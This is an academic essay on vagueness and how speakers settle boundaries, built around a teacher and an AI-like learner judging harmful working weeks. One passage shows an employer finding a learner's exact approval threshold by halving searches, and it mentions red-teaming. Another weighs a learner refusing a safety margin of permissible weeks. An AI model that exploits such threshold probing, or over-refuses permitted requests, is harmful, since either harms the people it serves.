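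The figures show that Bob doesn't need a boundary for "blue" to find the book. Parikh goes further and concludes that vague words have a use but no semantics, meaning that nothing fixes exactly what they apply to. The figures don't establish this, because Bob would find the book just as quickly if "blue" had a hidden boundary that neither speaker knew. Bob also has an advantage over a manager looking for a harmless roster, since he can read the title and know that he has the right book. The manager can find out whether the company doctor accepts the roster, and later whether the clerk falls ill, but neither is quite the same as finding out whether the roster was harmless.

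Parikh also explains why people who accept the tolerance premise of the sorites paradox rarely contradict themselves. Deriving a contradiction from "40 hours do no harm" and "72 hours do harm" takes all 32 of the one-hour steps between them. If we leave out a single step, such as the one from 55 to 56, we can make everything else true by imagining a boundary there. An argument that uses only a few of the steps therefore doesn't produce a contradiction. A learner that leads its teacher along the whole series, as in the forced march, makes her use every step.

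### Agreement as a fixed point

Ann and Bob never talk about what "blue" means. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, model what happens when people do adjust to each other. They treat a concept as a region in a *conceptual space*. The dimensions of this space are qualities such as hue or weight, and similar things lie close together in it. They assume these regions are *convex*, meaning that anything between two points in a region also belongs to it. Convex regions can be produced by choosing typical examples and assigning every other case to the nearest one. If a typical harmless week is 35 hours and a typical harmful one is 77, the boundary falls halfway between them, at 56.

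Warglien and Gärdenfors say a *meeting of minds* occurs when the parties' ways of representing things are compatible enough for the goals that made them talk. They describe a round of conversation as a function that takes the parties' states of mind before the round and gives their states after it. A *fixed point* is a combination of states that the function leaves unchanged, so another round would alter nothing. For example, when a child points at a dog, the adult looks, the child checks where the adult is looking, and they adjust until both are attending to the dog.

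Brouwer's theorem, from 1910, guarantees at least one fixed point under three conditions. The space of possible states must be convex. It must also be *compact*, which for ordinary spaces means bounded and including its own edges. The function must be *continuous*, so that slightly different states before a round lead to only slightly different states after it.

The reason is easy to see in one dimension. Suppose only the learner changes, and its state is a threshold L from 40 to 72 hours. Let f(L) be its threshold after the next round. Since f(L) is also from 40 to 72, the change f(L) − L is at least zero when L is 40 and at most zero when L is 72. Because f is continuous, the change must be zero for some L in that range, and a learner with that threshold keeps it.

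Without these conditions, a learner's threshold may never settle. A learner that jumps to 60 whenever its threshold is 56 or less, and to 52 whenever it is more, never settles because its responses are not continuous. A learner that can only hold a threshold of 40 or 70 can keep switching between them because the space is not convex. A learner that adds an hour after every answer, with no upper limit, never settles because the space is not bounded. Warglien and Gärdenfors think that real conversations roughly satisfy the conditions, because people describe similar things in similar ways. Words are separate units, but a finite set of typical examples can approximate a continuous function.

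Even when a fixed point exists, the theorem doesn't tell us how many there are or whether the parties will reach one. Suppose the teacher's line is at 56 hours and three learners start at 70:

| How the learner responds | Its successive thresholds | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| It moves half of the way towards 56 | 70, 63, 59.5, 57.75, … | 56 |
| It overcorrects, moving twice the distance to 56 | 70, 42, 70, 42, … | 56 |
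| It moves until the teacher stops objecting, which she does at a gap of four hours | 70, 60, 60, 60, … | every threshold from 52 to 60 |

The overcorrecting learner has a fixed point at 56 but never reaches it. Warglien and Gärdenfors argue that conversations converge if each contribution narrows down the possibilities. However, their formal condition only requires that no round adds states that weren't reachable after the one before. The overcorrecting learner meets this condition because its possible thresholds range from 40 to 72 after every round. To guarantee convergence to a single point, we need a stronger condition, for instance that each round reduces the distance between any two possible thresholds by a fixed proportion, as halving the gap does.

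When the teacher tolerates a gap of four hours, there are many fixed points, and where the learner stops depends on where it starts. A learner that starts at 70 stops at 60, and one that starts at 40 stops at 52. The teacher is satisfied with both, though they differ by eight hours.

The theorem also holds whether or not the parties are right. The fixed points in the table would be the same if harm really began at 52 hours, or if there were no fact about where it began. A fixed point is stable, but parties who reach one don't always agree. Warglien and Gärdenfors accept that people can believe they understand each other while meaning different things. In their example, a small child confuses age with height. When her mother says that an adult is older than a certain teenager, the child takes this to mean taller and nods. They both think they agree until the teenager turns up and is taller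 than the adult. Warglien and Gärdenfors also mention a 1960 American court case about a contract for "chicken", in which the parties had agreed on the word but not on which birds it covered.

### Deciding where to draw the line

The learners in the table and their teacher all have exact thresholds. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane denies that speakers normally have such thresholds. He rejects unknowable boundaries and holds instead that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines.

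On this view, people who talk to each other coordinate on constraints. Suppose the teacher has called a 66-hour week harmful and a 50-hour week harmless, and the learner has accepted both verdicts. They have then agreed that if they ever need to choose a shortest harmful week, it will be one from 51 to 66 hours. If the teacher later calls a 58-hour week harmful, the upper limit falls to 58. An epistemicist would say that the learner is now less uncertain about where the boundary is. For MacFarlane, there was no boundary to be uncertain about, and the two have decided a little more about where they would put one.

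MacFarlane's evidence is how we talk about borderline cases. If everyone knows an apple's size and it is a borderline case of "large", he finds it natural to say "we could count it as large" or "I can't decide whether to count it as large", and odd to say "it might be large". But if we are comparing the apple with a baseball whose size we can only estimate, we say that the apple might be as large as the baseball, and it would be strange to talk of deciding whether it is.

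A single statement can jointly constrain the facts and the decision about where to draw the line. Suppose the clerk's timesheet is hard to read, so he may have worked 57, 58 or 59 hours, and the parties haven't decided whether harm begins at 57, 58 or 59. There are nine combinations. If the teacher says "his week was harmful" and the learner agrees, they rule out the three in which his hours are below the line: 57 hours with a line at 58, 57 with a line at 59, and 58 with a line at 59. Every figure for his hours and every line is still possible, but if the timesheet turns out to read 57, they are committed to a line at 57. MacFarlane therefore represents what the parties have agreed on as a set of pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a place they might draw the line.

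Replacing exact lines with degrees would not make coordination easier. MacFarlane points out that there are many more ways to assign degrees than to draw a sharp line, so it would be harder for two parties to settle on the same assignment. Parikh found that people don't seem to share such degrees. In a test he ran in Sicily, participants gave very different values when rating how true it is that a handkerchief is an item of clothing.

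It is less clear that we speak of harm as something to be decided. People readily say that a 57-hour week "might be harmful", though they are often thinking of medical facts they don't know. If we already knew that the week added a 1-in-400 risk of serious illness, it would be more natural to ask whether we should count that as harm. MacFarlane's view also doesn't require us to treat all questions of value as decisions. He notes that even someone who thinks facts settle which of two things is better still has to explain where "good" begins, and can treat that as a decision. Similarly, it could be a fact that 57 hours harm the clerk more than 56 do, while the parties decide how much harm a week must do before they call it "harmful".

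This would let the learner be right or wrong about which weeks do more harm, while leaving it to settle with its teacher where to draw the line. But other people may also have a stake in where they draw it. If the company forbids harmful weeks, moving the line from 56 to 60 hours lets it demand up to four more hours from the clerk, who can object that the teacher and learner have decided badly.

### Close enough for the task

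*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes an answer to how much the parties need to settle when people work with AI systems. In its example, someone asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She imagines bold shapes and little text, but the system adds bright colours and cartoons. Both readings fit the request. The paper calls such differences *conceptual misalignment* when they affect the task. It lists vagueness as one source, since people may fill in an unstated threshold differently.

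An *alignment game* is a series of moves that reveals and repairs such a difference. One kind of move changes the information the other party relies on. For example, the requester might mention that children will see the poster from across a hallway. She can also change how the system thinks about the request by telling it to imagine a children's museum instead of a birthday party, or correct its interpretation directly by telling it to put readability ahead of novelty. In the clerk's case, a teacher might mention that the clerk drives home after his shift, ask the learner to picture his tenth month on the job, or tell it to count night hours double. Moves like these may bring teacher and learner closer to agreement than another verdict on 57 hours would.

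The game succeeds when the parties' alignment is *task-sufficient*, meaning that their remaining differences do not matter for what they are doing together. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this from having only small differences. A slight disagreement about a safety requirement can change what people decide, while a large one about a word's associations may change nothing. They developed the framework from existing research and more than 200 hours of discussion, and they illustrate it with examples but do not test it experimentally.

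The working week shows how much depends on the task. Suppose the teacher counts weeks as harmful from 56 hours and the learner from 60. They always disagree about the same four weeks, those of 56, 57, 58 and 59 hours, but how often this matters depends on which weeks come up:

| Weeks that come up, all equally often | Number of different weeks | Number in dispute | Share in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
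| 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 120 hours | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 to 128 hours | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 50 to 65 hours | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 56 to 59 hours | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A test on weeks from the whole range would show that the learner matches its teacher 97 per cent of the time. If the company then used the learner only for disputed rosters, which mostly lie between 50 and 65 hours, the learner would get the teacher's verdict wrong a quarter of the time, even though neither the learner's nor the teacher's judgments had changed.

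Disagreements become more frequent if someone looks for the disputed cases. Suppose an employer wants the longest week that the learner will approve. The learner answers consistently, so he can find the highest number of hours it will approve in at most seven questions, by repeatedly halving the interval. He then asks for 59 hours every time, and the teacher disagrees with every approval. Wanting longer weeks is enough to lead him there, even if he knows nothing about the teacher and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. People who red-team a language model look for such cases on purpose.

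A learner can guard against its own error if it knows how large that error might be and which kind of mistake is worse. If it knows that its line of 60 hours is within five hours of the teacher's, it can refuse every week of 55 hours or more. The employer's best request is then 54 hours, which the teacher also considers harmless. However, the learner refuses a 55-hour week that the teacher would allow, and if her line had been at 65, it would have refused ten week lengths that she would allow. This protection works only if it is clear which direction is cautious. If very short weeks also harm the clerk through low pay, refusing more hours is not always safer.

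Close-enough agreement can also fail when one learner teaches another. Suppose each learner stops learning once it is within four hours of its own teacher. The first may settle on 60 hours, a second taught by the first on 64, and a third taught by the second on 68. The third is then 12 hours from the original teacher. Parikh discusses the same problem with six socks from three slightly different pairs. Each pair looks the same as the next, so someone can match socks from neighbouring pairs until the two left over are visibly different. He solves this by pairing two socks only if they match exactly the same other socks. With learners, it is simpler to compare each one directly with the first teacher.

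### Close enough by what standard?

An opponent can object that "close enough" needs a standard of its own. If a gap of four hours is close enough, a gap of four hours and one minute seems to be as well, and we can build a sorites series out of gaps. We would then have replaced the question about "harmful" with a similar one about "close enough".

A vague standard causes trouble only near its borderline, which answers this part of the objection. Bob has no exact limit on how many books he is willing to look at, but 200 is clearly much better than 500. The parties can also compare the cost of their remaining disagreement with the cost of further questions. Suppose a manager submits 200 rosters a year, spread evenly from 50 to 65 hours, and each dispute costs him £30 in delays. A gap of four hours leads to 50 disputes a year, costing £1,500. Narrowing the gap to one hour would reduce this to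 £375, saving £1,125. If the questions needed to narrow it cost much more than that, and he only cares about the coming year, four hours is close enough.

Judging how much a dispute matters is harder if the manager wants to protect the clerk from harm. He would have to decide how bad it would be to let the clerk work 57 hours, which depends on whether, or how much, that would harm the clerk. "Close enough" would then mean "close enough to avoid harm", so the standard would contain the disputed word. He could instead measure sleep, accidents or sick days, but he would still have to say how many lost hours of sleep matter, and people who disagree about "harmful" may disagree about that too. The reply therefore works best when the parties can describe their purpose without using the disputed word.

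We must also choose what "enough" means. *Vagueness and linguistics* distinguishes two accounts of loose talk, such as calling a 59-and-a-half-hour week "60 hours". On the first, what we say is strictly false but true enough for the conversation. On the second, it is true, because the conversation loosens what its truth requires. An internalist about "harmful" needs something like the second account. If the learner's verdicts are only "true enough", they must approximate a strict truth, and we must again ask what fixes that truth.

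### Finitely many answers and endless continuations

Past agreement might also be no reason to expect future agreement. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, and if she meant quus, she should now say 5.

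Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about her determines that she meant plus, not just that we can't tell which function she meant. Any instructions she gave herself consist of more words, which can also be interpreted in strange ways. Her dispositions don't settle what she meant either, because they cover only numbers she could live long enough to add, and they include dispositions to make mistakes.

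The same holds for "harmful". Suppose ten yes-or-no factors matter, which makes 1,024 possible cases, and the teacher has judged 1,000 of them. The remaining 24 can be filled in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. The learner may match every answer so far and still differ from her on all 24. In reality, new situations keep bringing factors that nobody had thought of, so there is no limit to the number of ways to extend her answers.

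We can try to exclude the strange continuations by restricting what can be a concept. If concepts are convex, as Warglien and Gärdenfors propose, a teacher who has called 30 and 50 hours harmless has also committed herself to calling every week between them harmless. This is one reason Gärdenfors thinks convex concepts are easier to learn. But whether a concept is convex depends on the dimensions we use. Along a scale of hours, "harmful" may not be convex, because very short and very long weeks can both harm the clerk while a 40-hour week does not. In Mapping Ignorance's *Meaning and the meeting of minds* (2013), a critic of the theory asks where the basic dimensions come from, since they seem to be concepts too. A sceptic can ask the same thing, and add that nothing shows the teacher and the learner use the same dimensions.

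The better reply for an internalist is to admit that nothing guarantees future agreement, but deny that the parties need a guarantee. Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, takes this approach. We say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough when we check them, and this practice is useful. People tend to continue in similar ways after the same few examples. When they don't, they usually notice and can clear up the difference. An account with an external standard faces a version of the same problem, since it must explain what makes the teacher's word refer to one extension and not to another that fits everything she has said.

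This is enough for agreement, but it makes correctness harder to understand. Wittgenstein says that if whatever seems right to a person with a private language is right, we can't talk about "right" at all. A teacher and a learner who have only each other to check against are in a similar position. If they both settle on 58 hours, and nothing beyond their own judgments and purposes counts, they can discover a mistake only if one of those judgments or purposes gives them a reason to think they made one. Internalists can appeal to a larger community, which might correct them both, but then the same question arises for the community.

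### Does clarification only postpone the problem?

Even parties who want only agreement need some idea of what they are trying to agree on. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers leave this unspecified when they write values as plain text, such as "be helpful to users". If a student asks an AI system to answer a take-home exam, the system could give the answers to help him pass, refuse to help him learn, or explain the ideas without the answers to balance the two. It could ask him what he wants, but the paper says that this "only defers the problem", because a system with no idea of what counts as a value cannot tell whether it has understood one.

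In the clerk's case, the learner might ask what "harmful" means and be told "too exhausting", then ask what counts as too exhausting and be told "when he has no life outside work". Each answer gives the learner more words to interpret. The learner also can't tell whether the teacher is expressing something she cares about, repeating a slogan or worrying about the company's insurance. Edelman and colleagues add that asking more questions doesn't solve this, because the learner could ask about infinitely many comparisons and needs some idea of what values are to choose the few that will reveal them.

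Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which specify what kind of thing a value is without specifying which values people should have. A thick model might admit only criteria that people regard as part of living well, and exclude those that merely serve some further end. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one in a way the person can recognise, for instance by correcting an omission. In one method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to identify what they would pay attention to when answering her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than to record "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

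Wittgenstein offers a way to resist the objection. He says an explanation is meant to prevent misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one we can imagine. If the teacher and the learner agree about every roster for the coming month, they can draw up the rosters without a theory of value. Clarification can stop there, even though each answer could have led to another question.

This is convincing for the coming month, but less so if the company then uses the learner for fishermen, nurses and fourteen-year-olds. Edelman and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems act further from the situations people had in mind when they wrote the instructions. A few verdicts on the clerk's hours won't show the learner how to judge a night nurse's hours. The teacher's reason for objecting to long weeks, that they leave no time for sleep or family, would give it some guidance. So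 there is a good case for asking about reasons, and for having some view about which ones are relevant.

Even with a thick model, the learner wouldn't know where harm begins. Suppose the learner knows that the teacher cares about the clerk having time for his family. How much time is enough is still vague, so she and the learner may agree completely about why long weeks are bad, yet one may draw the line at 56 hours and the other at 60. "Part of living well" also has borderline cases. A thick model helps most when the teacher's answers are ambiguous or irrelevant, and when the learner has to extend them to new kinds of cases. If the parties have to decide about a 57-hour week, they can ask more questions to narrow their difference, choose a line together, or accept that the difference is small enough for their purposes.

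## Does clarification find a boundary or create one?

When a teacher and a learner agree to draw the line at a 58-hour week, both know they are making a decision. But a teacher who answers questions one at a time may make decisions without noticing. She says that a 58-hour week is harmful, and the learner records this as a fact about what she means by "harmful", though it may not have been a fact until she said it.

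### Accommodation and open texture

David Lewis described how this can happen in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game, where the score determines what the players may do next. A batter who walks to first base after three balls is out of order, because the rules require four. In conversation, however, the score tends to adjust so that what people say counts as acceptable, which Lewis called *accommodation*. If someone says that France is hexagonal and nobody objects, the standards of precision loosen enough for the remark to be acceptable. If someone objects, the standards tighten, and Lewis thought they tighten more easily than they loosen.

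Suppose a company doctor says "that 58-hour week was harmful" and the manager answers "then let's shorten it". For the rest of the meeting, they use "harmful" to cover 58-hour weeks, and the manager would sound odd if he called a 61-hour week harmless. He could have prevented this by objecting at once. Next month, they may start from a different remark and use a different standard.

In *Vagueness in Context* (2006), Stewart Shapiro makes this freedom part of what vagueness is. Silk's *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* (2019) explains that, on theories like Shapiro's, the rules of the language and the facts put some cases inside a word's extension and others outside it, and leave a gap. Speakers can truthfully "go either way" on a case in the gap, depending on their purposes. Shapiro calls this *open texture*, borrowing the phrase from Friedrich Waismann, who had used it for our inability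 to foresee every case a word might have to cover.

On this view, a teacher who calls a 57-hour week harmful on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, in separate conversations, need not be wrong on either day. A learner that repeats her first verdict on Monday is correct, but only because she gave it. If the learner repeats that verdict on Tuesday as a discovery about harm, it has misunderstood what it learned.

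### The forced march

Tolerance limits the teacher's freedom, and the *forced march* puts the two in conflict. Somewhere between 40 and 72 hours she must stop saying "not harmful", even if she only falls silent. In the ordinary sorites paradox we can reject a premise, but here there is none to reject because the switch is something she does.

On Shapiro's account, the switch also retracts some earlier verdicts. Suppose she says "not harmful" up to 57 hours and "harmful" at 58. If both verdicts stood, she would be treating two weeks differently over a single hour. So when she calls 58 hours harmful, she implicitly takes back her verdict on 57, and on some of the weeks before that, though it is vague how many. The halving search described earlier treats every answer as permanent, so it would keep relying on verdicts she has withdrawn.

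An experiment with colours found something similar. The philosopher Diana Raffman and two psychologists, Angela Brown and Del Lindsey, showed people a series of patches running from clear blue to clear green. In the procedure described in U of T Mississauga's *Out of the blue*, people classified each patch as blue, green or borderline. As soon as someone switched from "blue" to "green", the researchers showed the previous patch again, and the person now called it green too. Raffman calls this *hysteresis*, a system's tendency to remain in a state it has entered. According to *Unruly Words*, a review of her 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks it solves the forced march. The speaker can change her verdict without drawing a line between two neighbouring patches, because once she has changed it, she would give both patches the new verdict.

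Hysteresis also makes the switching point depend on whether the questions go up or down the scale. If the teacher shows this effect when asked about hours, she might keep saying "not harmful" up to 62 as the number rises and keep saying "harmful" down to 54 as it falls. A learner would then put her line at 63 hours if it asked only in ascending order, and at 54 if it asked only in descending order.

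Other experiments found the opposite pattern. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* reports two studies in which people classified squares on the borders between green and blue and between yellow and orange. The researchers looked for hysteresis but mainly found *enhanced contrast*: people left the first category early. Raffman's own data contain both effects. Enhanced contrast matters for her solution to the forced march. If people leave each category early, a teacher who has just called 58 hours harmful may go back to "not harmful" when asked again about 57, and then the two neighbours do get different verdicts. Still, in all of these experiments, the order of the questions affected where the line fell.

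In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, Raffman (2017) argues that if ordinary colour words name colours, colours are not physical properties of objects. Her reason is that people's verdicts on a patch varied with the order in which they judged the patches, although the patches and the lighting stayed the same. A defender of physical colours could say that one of the two verdicts on a patch is wrong. But Raffman points out that even epistemicists regard such speakers as competent, and she suspects that people could not apply vague words to a continuously changing scale without these order effects.

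### When clear cases become rare

The mix of cases, like the order of questions, can shift where a teacher draws the line. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when clear cases become less common. In their first study, Harvard students saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For half of the students, half of the dots always came from the bluer half of the range. For the others, that share began at 50 per cent, started to fall after 200 dots, and was 6 per cent from the 351st dot onwards.

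In the group with a constant mixture, the response curves for the first and last 200 dots were almost identical. In the other group, the curve had shifted, and students now called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Six further studies varied the design:

| Study | Participants | Question | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Is this dot blue? | The basic version |
| 2 | 39 | Is this dot blue? | Researchers announced that blue dots would become rarer |
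| 3 | 91 | Is this dot blue? | Some students had to try to be consistent, some of them for a possible $10 bonus |
| 4 | 37 | Is this dot blue? | For some students, the share fell all at once |
| 5 | 22 | Is this dot blue? | Blue dots became more common |
| 6 | 48 | Is this person a threat? | Computer-generated faces replaced the dots |
| 7 | 84 | Should this study go ahead? | Short research proposals replaced the dots |

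The concept widened in every study in which clear cases became rarer, and it narrowed in study 5. The bonus in study 3 weakened the effect without removing it, and the instruction to be consistent did not help on its own.

Study 7 comes closest to testing judgments about harm. The students, acting as an ethics board, judged 240 proposals that other people had already rated. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant that supposedly relieves itching but actually causes it. When the clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

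Levari and colleagues write that the changes occurred when they "should not have", but acknowledge that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. So the studies show that people who were trying to hold a standard constant failed to do so, but not that their later verdicts were worse than their earlier ones.

The consequences for a workplace could be large. Suppose half of the rosters that the company doctor sees are for 75-hour weeks and half are for 55-hour weeks. She rejects all of the 75-hour rosters and 10 per cent of the 55-hour ones, which is 55 per cent overall. The company then cuts the share of 75-hour rosters to 6 per cent. If her standard stayed the same, she would now reject about 15 per cent overall. If it has widened so that she rejects 40 per cent of the 55-hour rosters, she rejects about 44 per cent overall, and most of the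 improvement no longer shows in the rejection rate. A learner can cause the same shift by accident if it can already predict her verdict on long weeks and queries her only about shorter ones, because she then sees a run of cases in which nothing is clearly harmful.

How widely the effect holds is less certain. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin bodies* (Dolan, 2022) reports that Sean Devine and colleagues extended the finding to women's judgments of body weight. But *Report #11* (Svoboda and Metskas, 2024) points out that two of that study's hypotheses had non-significant results, and says the paper should have discussed what this meant for its claims. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the original finding with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which scarcity has the opposite effect. When targets are rare, people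 miss more of them and are less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. A safety inspector looking for rare violations might therefore become stricter or more lenient. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) asks whether the effect is universal or depends on context.

### Precedent

Courts have long settled vague words one case at a time, and they do it more openly than the teacher does. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a *penumbra* of doubtful cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a skateboard. Hart held that existing law does not settle such doubtful cases, so the judge has to use discretion. In a system of precedent, the judge's ruling then binds later courts.

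Suppose a tribunal must decide whether employers have harmed their clerks, in cases that differ only in weekly hours. It has ruled that a 60-hour week is not harmful and that a 70-hour week is. If longer weeks are never less harmful, these rulings also settle every week under 60 hours and every week over 70. Only the nine weeks from 61 to 69 hours remain open. A ruling that a 65-hour week is harmful would also settle 66 to 69, leaving only the four from 61 to 64.

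How the tribunal fills the gap can depend entirely on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose it follows a rule that seems sensible, treating each open case like the closest one already decided and following the more recent if two are equally close. If the cases arrive in ascending order from 61 to 69, 61 is closest to 60, so it is not harmful, 62 is closest to 61, and the tribunal ends by calling 69 hours harmless. If they arrive in descending order, the same reasoning makes every one of them harmful. The first harmful week is therefore 70 hours in one order and 61 in the other. The tribunal applies the rule correctly at every step in both orders, so any error must be in the rule itself.

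Because real cases differ in more than one respect, a court's reasons matter as well as its verdicts. John Horty's *reason model* of precedent formalizes this. When a court decides a case, it names some of the factors on the winning side as sufficient for its decision. This commits it to ranking those factors, taken together, above all the factors present on the losing side. A later court may decide as it likes, provided it does not reverse a ranking established by earlier cases.

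Suppose every clerk works 65 hours. Night work and twelve-hour shifts count towards harm, while consent, good pay and free weekends count against it. The tribunal rules that the first clerk's week was harmful *because he worked nights*.

| Clerk | Towards harm | Against harm | Is the tribunal bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nights, twelve-hour shifts | consent, good pay | No: it rules "harmful" because of the nights |
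| Second | nights | consent | Yes: it must rule "harmful" |
| Third | nights | consent, free weekends | No: it may rule either way |

In symbols, the first ruling establishes

{nights} > {consent, good pay}.

Consent alone can't weigh more than consent and good pay together, so {nights} > {consent} follows. The second clerk must therefore win, even though his case for harm seems weaker in one way, since he does not work twelve-hour shifts. If the tribunal had given nights and long shifts together as its reason in the first case, it would have been free to decide the second either way. In the third case, no earlier ruling ranks nights against consent combined with free weekends. The tribunal can *distinguish* the first case, as lawyers put it, and rule the week harmless. That ruling adds {consent, free weekends} > {nights}, which is consistent with the earlier rulings and binds the tribunal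 in later cases.

Suppose two teachers give the same verdict on the first clerk, one because of his nights and the other because of his nights and shifts together. Their reasons commit them to different things about the second clerk, and a learner that records only its teacher's verdicts would miss that difference.

### What a theory of vagueness decides about law

The philosopher Scott Soames argues roughly that epistemicists must see judges as finding boundaries, while believers in open texture must see judges as making them. Silk disputes this. Imagine two towns that ban vehicles from their parks, one to reduce pollution and the other to reduce overcrowding. A judge could reasonably allow skateboards in the first town and forbid them in the second. If the meaning of "vehicle" leaves open whether skateboards count, she can do this without departing from the existing law. According to Soames,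 an epistemicist judge can't, because she believes skateboards already either are or aren't vehicles. Since they resemble cars more than they resemble things that are clearly not vehicles, they probably are vehicles, so she should forbid them in both towns. The epistemicist would then lose one of the main benefits of vague laws, which is that they leave hard cases to someone who will know more about them.

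Silk replies that, for epistemicists, what a word applies to depends on how people use it, and lawmakers' reasons for using a word may be part of how they used it. Each town's purpose would then be evidence about what "vehicle" covers in its own ordinance. He also constructs an epistemicist theory of law in which judges have real discretion. On this theory, the word has a sharp but unknowable boundary before the ruling, the law lets the judge proceed as if the boundary lay on either side of the case, and her ruling determines what the word means afterwards. Conversely, someone who thinks vague words have no fixed boundaries can hold that legal practice requires judges to act as if the law had already fixed one.

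Silk shows that these combinations are consistent, though not that they are plausible. Their consistency is enough to show that a theory of vagueness doesn't entail a theory of judging. He adds that hard cases can look arbitrary to the public whichever theory is right. An employer fined for a 65-hour week will complain that he had no way of knowing it was forbidden, and his complaint is about as strong whether the boundary was hidden or didn't exist.

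Silk also clarifies what a ruling can create. If we used "leg" to mean "tail", the sentence "horses have one leg" would express a truth, but horses would still not have one leg, because how many legs a horse has does not depend on our words. On his epistemicist theory, the same holds for the tribunal. After it rules that 65 hours are harmful, the sentence "a 65-hour week is harmful" may express a truth that it did not express before. But a clerk who worked 65 hours the week before the ruling was as tired and as likely to fall ill as one who works them now. A tribunal can create a boundary for the word, but it changes what long hours do to people only through the rosters that employers draw up in response.

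### Independent exchanges

We can't tell from a single exchange whether it found or created a boundary, because either way the learner ends with a stable line that the teacher accepts. A better test is to run many exchanges. We could recruit a hundred teacher-learner pairs from one community, give them the same information about the clerk, and keep the pairs from communicating with each other. Fifty pairs would work upwards from 40 hours and fifty downwards from 72. We need many pairs in each direction because teachers would differ even if direction had no effect. If the end points within each direction have a standard deviation of five hours, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/50), or one hour, so a real gap of three hours would usually be clear.

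| Upward exchanges end at | Downward exchanges end at | What has affected the line |
|---|---|---|
| 57 to 59 hours | 57 to 59 hours | Something common to all the pairs |
| 62 to 64 hours | 52 to 54 hours | The order of the questions |
| 45 to 70 hours | 45 to 70 hours | Something that varies between pairs, other than order |

The first pattern would be good evidence that the individual exchanges did not create the line, since they would be unlikely to all create the same one by chance. It would not show that they had found where harm begins. Perhaps all the pairs settled near 58 because they had grown up with the same labour laws, or because they disliked going up to a round number like 60. We can test for some shared biases by changing something that should not matter. If we describe the same weeks in eight-hour shifts and the common line moves to a whole number of shifts, then round numbers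 helped determine where it fell. We could also vary how many clearly harmful weeks each pair sees, which Levari and colleagues' results suggest would shift the line. No such test could distinguish a shared standard from a bias that every teacher has under all conditions.

The tribunal example shows how much the line could vary if exchanges create the boundary. Suppose the nine open cases come up in random order, and the tribunal tosses a coin whenever precedent leaves it free. The line then has an 18.5 per cent chance of falling at 61 hours and the same chance of falling at 70, but only a 6.7 per cent chance of falling at 65. The extremes are more likely because a line at 61 needs only one particular ruling, that 61 hours are harmful, whereas a line at 65 needs two, that 64 hours are not harmful and that 65 are. Two such tribunals would end with the same line about 12 per cent of the time.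 Each would have a complete and consistent body of law, and could cite precedent for every later decision.

Someone who believes in an external standard can reply that scatter in people's answers may just be error. Ten people estimating a mountain's height by eye will give ten answers, but the mountain still has one height. Order effects can also occur when there is a fact to get right. In John Locke's example, water at a single temperature feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water.

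The reply is correct as far as it goes, but we have no instrument for harm comparable to a thermometer for the water or surveying instruments for the mountain. We could still learn something by giving the pairs better medical evidence and more time. If the scatter shrinks, some of it was due to ordinary ignorance. If it doesn't, an epistemicist will say that the pairs are still guessing about a hidden line, and a believer in open texture will say that they are free to draw it where they like. Even a cluster of end points around 56 hours wouldn't show which of them is right, because people's inclination to call a week harmful also increases gradually, and near 56 hours they may be as inclined to call it harmful as not. The test can therefore show how much a line depends on the history of a particular exchange, but it can't rule out a boundary that no exchange can detect.

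### Whether speakers control what their words refer to

Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) supports a stronger externalist reply, that exchanges do not normally determine boundaries even when the parties intend them to. Pollock (2020), in *Content internalism and conceptual engineering*, summarises Cappelen as claiming that the mechanisms that change what words mean are too complex, unstable and unsystematic for us to grasp, and that the process is largely beyond our control. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that, on this kind of view, we may be changing a word's meaning without being able to tell. If Cappelen is right, one tribunal could settle on 61 hours and another on 70 without either having moved the boundary of the ordinary word "harmful", and the difference would show only that people had said different things.

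*Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020) argues that we should reject the claim that reference is inscrutable, and that Cappelen's most radical conclusions about changing our concepts then lose their support. This matters for the test because, if reference were inscrutable, we could not learn anything about what "harmful" refers to from any pattern of end points. Rejecting inscrutability does not show that speakers have much control over reference. We might be able to tell that "harmful" had come to cover 58-hour weeks after a decade of rulings, and also that no single ruling had caused the change.

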